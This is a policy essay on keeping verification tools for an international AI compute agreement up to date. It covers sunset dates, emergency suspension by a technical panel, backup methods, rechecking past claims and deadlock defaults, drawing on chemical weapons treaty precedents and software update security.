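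The agreement would set a standard, such as a maximum soundness error for each kind of claim, and the inspecting body would decide which modes met it. A fixed list of modes alone would soon be out of date. In August 2020, two months after the OPCW's new chemical list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on it. Kelle reports that the agent's structure combined features of several chemicals that members had just added.

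Letting the inspecting body raise the minimum version would stop hosts from staying on old ones, but it could also lead to forced upgrades. A state with influence over that body might push it to require a tool that only the state's own companies make, or one that reveals more about a rival's models. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a similar risk by excluding parts of its confidentiality rules, and its rules on challenge inspections, from its simplified procedure for technical changes. An AI agreement could let the inspecting body raise the minimum only to tools that hosts had already certified and that revealed no more than an agreed amount. Anything more intrusive would need the states' consent.

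Certification gives the host back part of its veto, because the host can keep finding faults in the new tool. Certification should therefore begin long before the old tool needs replacing, with a deadline for raising specific, testable objections.

An attacker who stole enough signing keys could also set the floor too high. In what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises a version number far above the true one, so that genuine updates look like rollbacks. If the newest tool were version 6 and the attacker set the floor at 900, every device would reject all evidence. The Update Framework recovers by replacing the affected keys and making devices delete their stored version records. Inspection devices would need a similar reset, but it would also remove their protection against rollback, so only the holders of the top-level keys should be able to order one.

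### Sunset dates agreed at signature

The parties should also give every tool an expiry date when they sign the agreement. They may find it easier to agree then than later, because they know less about who will benefit from keeping a particular tool. With an expiry date in place, a party that wants to keep an old tool has to persuade the others to extend it, rather than just block its removal.

Expiry dates put the Open Skies sensor rules back on the agenda. In The Update Framework, all trust expires unless somebody renews it. An early guide to the framework suggests an expiry period of one to six weeks, to balance giving every computer time to update against retiring revoked keys quickly.

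An AI agreement would need both long and short validity periods. A tool might remain valid for four years, but each signed list that names it could expire after two weeks. If inspectors withdrew the tool early, a host that cut a device off from the network could keep the old list in use for at most two weeks, provided the host couldn't turn back the device's clock.

A party can also exploit a known date. Finke warns that if AI developers expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse, they can use the time before it expires to prepare for faster development, and that lobbyists can organise around the date. When a single tool is due to expire, a host might similarly delay certifying its replacement, hoping to leave the inspector with no accepted tool, or demand a concession in return for finishing on time.

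Staggered expiry dates would reduce this risk. If the inspector relies on two tools with four-year lives, they could expire two years apart, so a delay would never remove both at once. The agreement could also let the inspecting body grant a single extension of, say, six months, but only for a tool that still met the standard.

### What happens when a new tool fails

A failure report should never bring back a tool that the inspector has retired, since that would repeat the browser fallback that POODLE exploited. When a check fails in The Update Framework, the device discards the new file, stops the update and reports the failure, but it can try again later.

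If the host of an AI inspection reported that the new tool was broken, inspectors would record that evidence is missing for that site and period. The host would then have to allow an equally strong substitute, such as on-site inspectors, until engineers had repaired the tool. The host would therefore not benefit from a false report.

An honest host could suffer under this rule. New equipment can fail, and a rival that supplied a faulty device could leave the host without a clean finding. A trial period of perhaps three months would help. Both tools would run at every site, but only the old tool's results would count, and engineers would fix whatever failed. The trial needs a fixed end date because the old tool's weaknesses remain exploitable until then. A host could still report a failure on the first day after the trial, but it would have to explain why the new tool had worked the day before.

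### Suspending a broken tool

Sunset dates don't help when a tool breaks years before its date, and the convention's simplified procedure has no emergency step. The guardian that can stop a flawed RISC Zero verifier is a closer model. In an AI agreement, a small technical panel drawn from several states could have a similar power.

Suppose an agreement covers a host that declares two training runs a month. Each run uses 5 × 10^24 operations, and the agreement forbids any single run above 10^26. Researchers then publish a way to fool the tool that checks these declarations. The number of runs that the inspector checks with the broken tool depends on how long it takes to withdraw it:

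| Procedure | Time | Runs checked with the broken tool | Computation in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension by a small panel | 1 month | 2 | 10^25 |
| Chemical weapons procedure, no objection | about 12 months | about 24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Amendment | 18 months | 36 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Chemical weapons procedure, as in 2018–2020 | about 20 months | about 39 | 2 × 10^26 |

If suspension takes one month, the unreliable checks cover only a tenth of the computation needed to reach the limit. That timing is realistic if the panel decides within 16 days and the old list expires within another 14. If the change takes an 18-month amendment instead, the unreliable checks cover almost twice the limit, so a host that lied about all of these runs could have trained a forbidden model.

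The panel's voting rule determines who can abuse it. Suppose it has nine members, any three can suspend a tool, and five can lift the suspension. A state that wanted to keep a broken tool in use would need seven members on its side to prevent a suspension. By contrast, a single objection kept the old chemical list in force for months.

A low threshold leads to more false alarms. Three members could suspend a sound tool just before a rival's most important training run, and the host might have to wait while the panel investigated. The three members might even stage the evidence. Finke points out a similar weakness in making the end of an AI agreement depend on an absence of AI incidents, because anyone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause one. The other six members could end a false alarm only after checking the claimed attack, which can take weeks.

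The agreement could require the panel to vote on lifting a suspension after 30 days and every month after that. A suspension should not lapse by itself, because the host could then get a broken tool back by delaying the investigation. The host should be able to continue training during a suspension if it keeps all its records, so that a false alarm leads to a finding but doesn't make it lose a month's work.

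### Keeping a second method in use

Suspension stops the inspector from relying on bad evidence but doesn't replace it. In the example, if engineers need 18 months to build a replacement, the inspector avoids wrongly trusting 34 runs but can't check them, so the inspector needs another method already in use. Baker describes how inspectors could check AI chips with at least three layers of defence, an approach adapted from nuclear verification.

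Suppose one method misses a violation 5% of the time and another misses it 20% of the time. If they fail independently and the host has to pass both, a violation escapes only 1% of the time. If the first method breaks, a violation escapes 20% of the time, compared with 100% if there were no second method. The inspector could make up some of the loss by using the remaining method more, for instance by rerunning a larger sample of training segments. The parties could agree in advance to increase its use whenever a method is suspended.

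The host would then pay more whenever the panel suspended a tool, which gives its rivals another reason to raise false alarms. A second method also doubles the equipment that the host has to certify and creates another way for information to leak. If each method wrongly flags an honest run 2% of the time, using both raises the rate to about 4%. The methods also need to differ enough that one discovery doesn't break both. This is hard to guarantee, since even separate proof systems have shared the same kind of error.

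### Rechecking earlier claims

The two runs the inspector checked in the last month before the suspension still need attention, and there may be many more, because the exposure window may have opened well before researchers published the attack. If the host found the flaw six months before publication, another 12 runs would be in doubt.

When the longer list of chemicals took effect, the OPCW applied it to existing facilities as well as new ones. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out what the change meant for member states. Kelle explains that a state's duties depended on whether it had already declared a Schedule 1 facility and whether it worked with the newly listed chemicals there.

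States did not have to declare facilities that they had dismantled before the change took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz give the example of Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say they developed novichoks. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site, a month after Britain accused it of the Skripal poisoning. Russia said the reason was that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. Whatever its motive, Russia would not have to declare the site if it completed the demolition before June 2020.

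An AI host could delete training records much faster than a state can demolish a laboratory. The host's duty to keep records should therefore begin when it makes a claim and last until the inspector has had time to recheck that claim with a newer tool. If the inspector withdrew a tool, every claim that depended on it would become unverified again. If the host could no longer produce the records for a claim, the claim would stay unverified and the host would have breached its duty to keep them.

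Quick suspension limits the computation needed for rechecking. If the inspector rechecks a run by repeating a tenth of it, rechecking two runs takes a fifth of the computation of one full run, and rechecking 36 takes as much as 3.6 full runs. A delay in replacing a tool would therefore add computing costs as well as leave a gap in the evidence, and the parties should agree when they sign on who will pay those costs.

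An inspector, or a state with influence over one, might abuse this rule by withdrawing a tool just to reopen old cases and see a company's secrets again. To limit this, the inspector could recheck only claims that depended on the withdrawn tool, ask only the original question, and check a random sample when many claims were affected.

### If the parties can't agree

Even with these rules, the parties may reach a deadline without agreeing on a new tool, so the agreement needs a default. The default will also influence the negotiations, because a party that prefers it has little reason to compromise.

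| Default | Example | Who may gain from deadlock | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old version continues | Chemical list after an objection | A host that can defeat the old tool | A veto freezes the old version |
| The new version takes effect | Chemical list when the Council supports a change and nobody objects | The party that designed the new tool | A forced upgrade |
| The inspector issues no conclusion | IAEA policy on the original Small Quantities Protocol | A host with something to hide, or a rival that wants to deny it a clean finding | No accepted tool |

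Finke proposes a different kind of default for an agreement as a whole. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. If unanimity seemed unlikely, he suggests letting a designated subset of the signatories decide. This could also work for replacing a tool, but a state outside the subset would have less reason to accept the result.

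The best default in a dispute over tools depends on the condition of the old tool and whether a replacement has been certified. If the old tool still meets the agreed standard, it can safely stay in use until its sunset date, and a party that proposed a more intrusive tool gains nothing from deadlock. If the host has certified a replacement by that date, the replacement should take effect without another vote, because the host has had its chance to object. It is best to withhold a conclusion only when the tool is broken or expired and has no certified replacement, since any finding would then be misleading.

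A host that wanted to avoid inspection might be happy with no conclusion, so this default needs a consequence. Using compute accounting, the inspector could treat the computation in every unverified run as unexplained and add it up. At 10^25 operations a month, the host in the example would reach the limit of 10^26 after ten months, and the inspector could then no longer rule out a forbidden training run. The agreement could require the host to stop large training runs before that point. A rival could try to force such a stop by blocking the replacement, so this requirement should not apply to a host that has accepted the new tool or an equally strong substitute.
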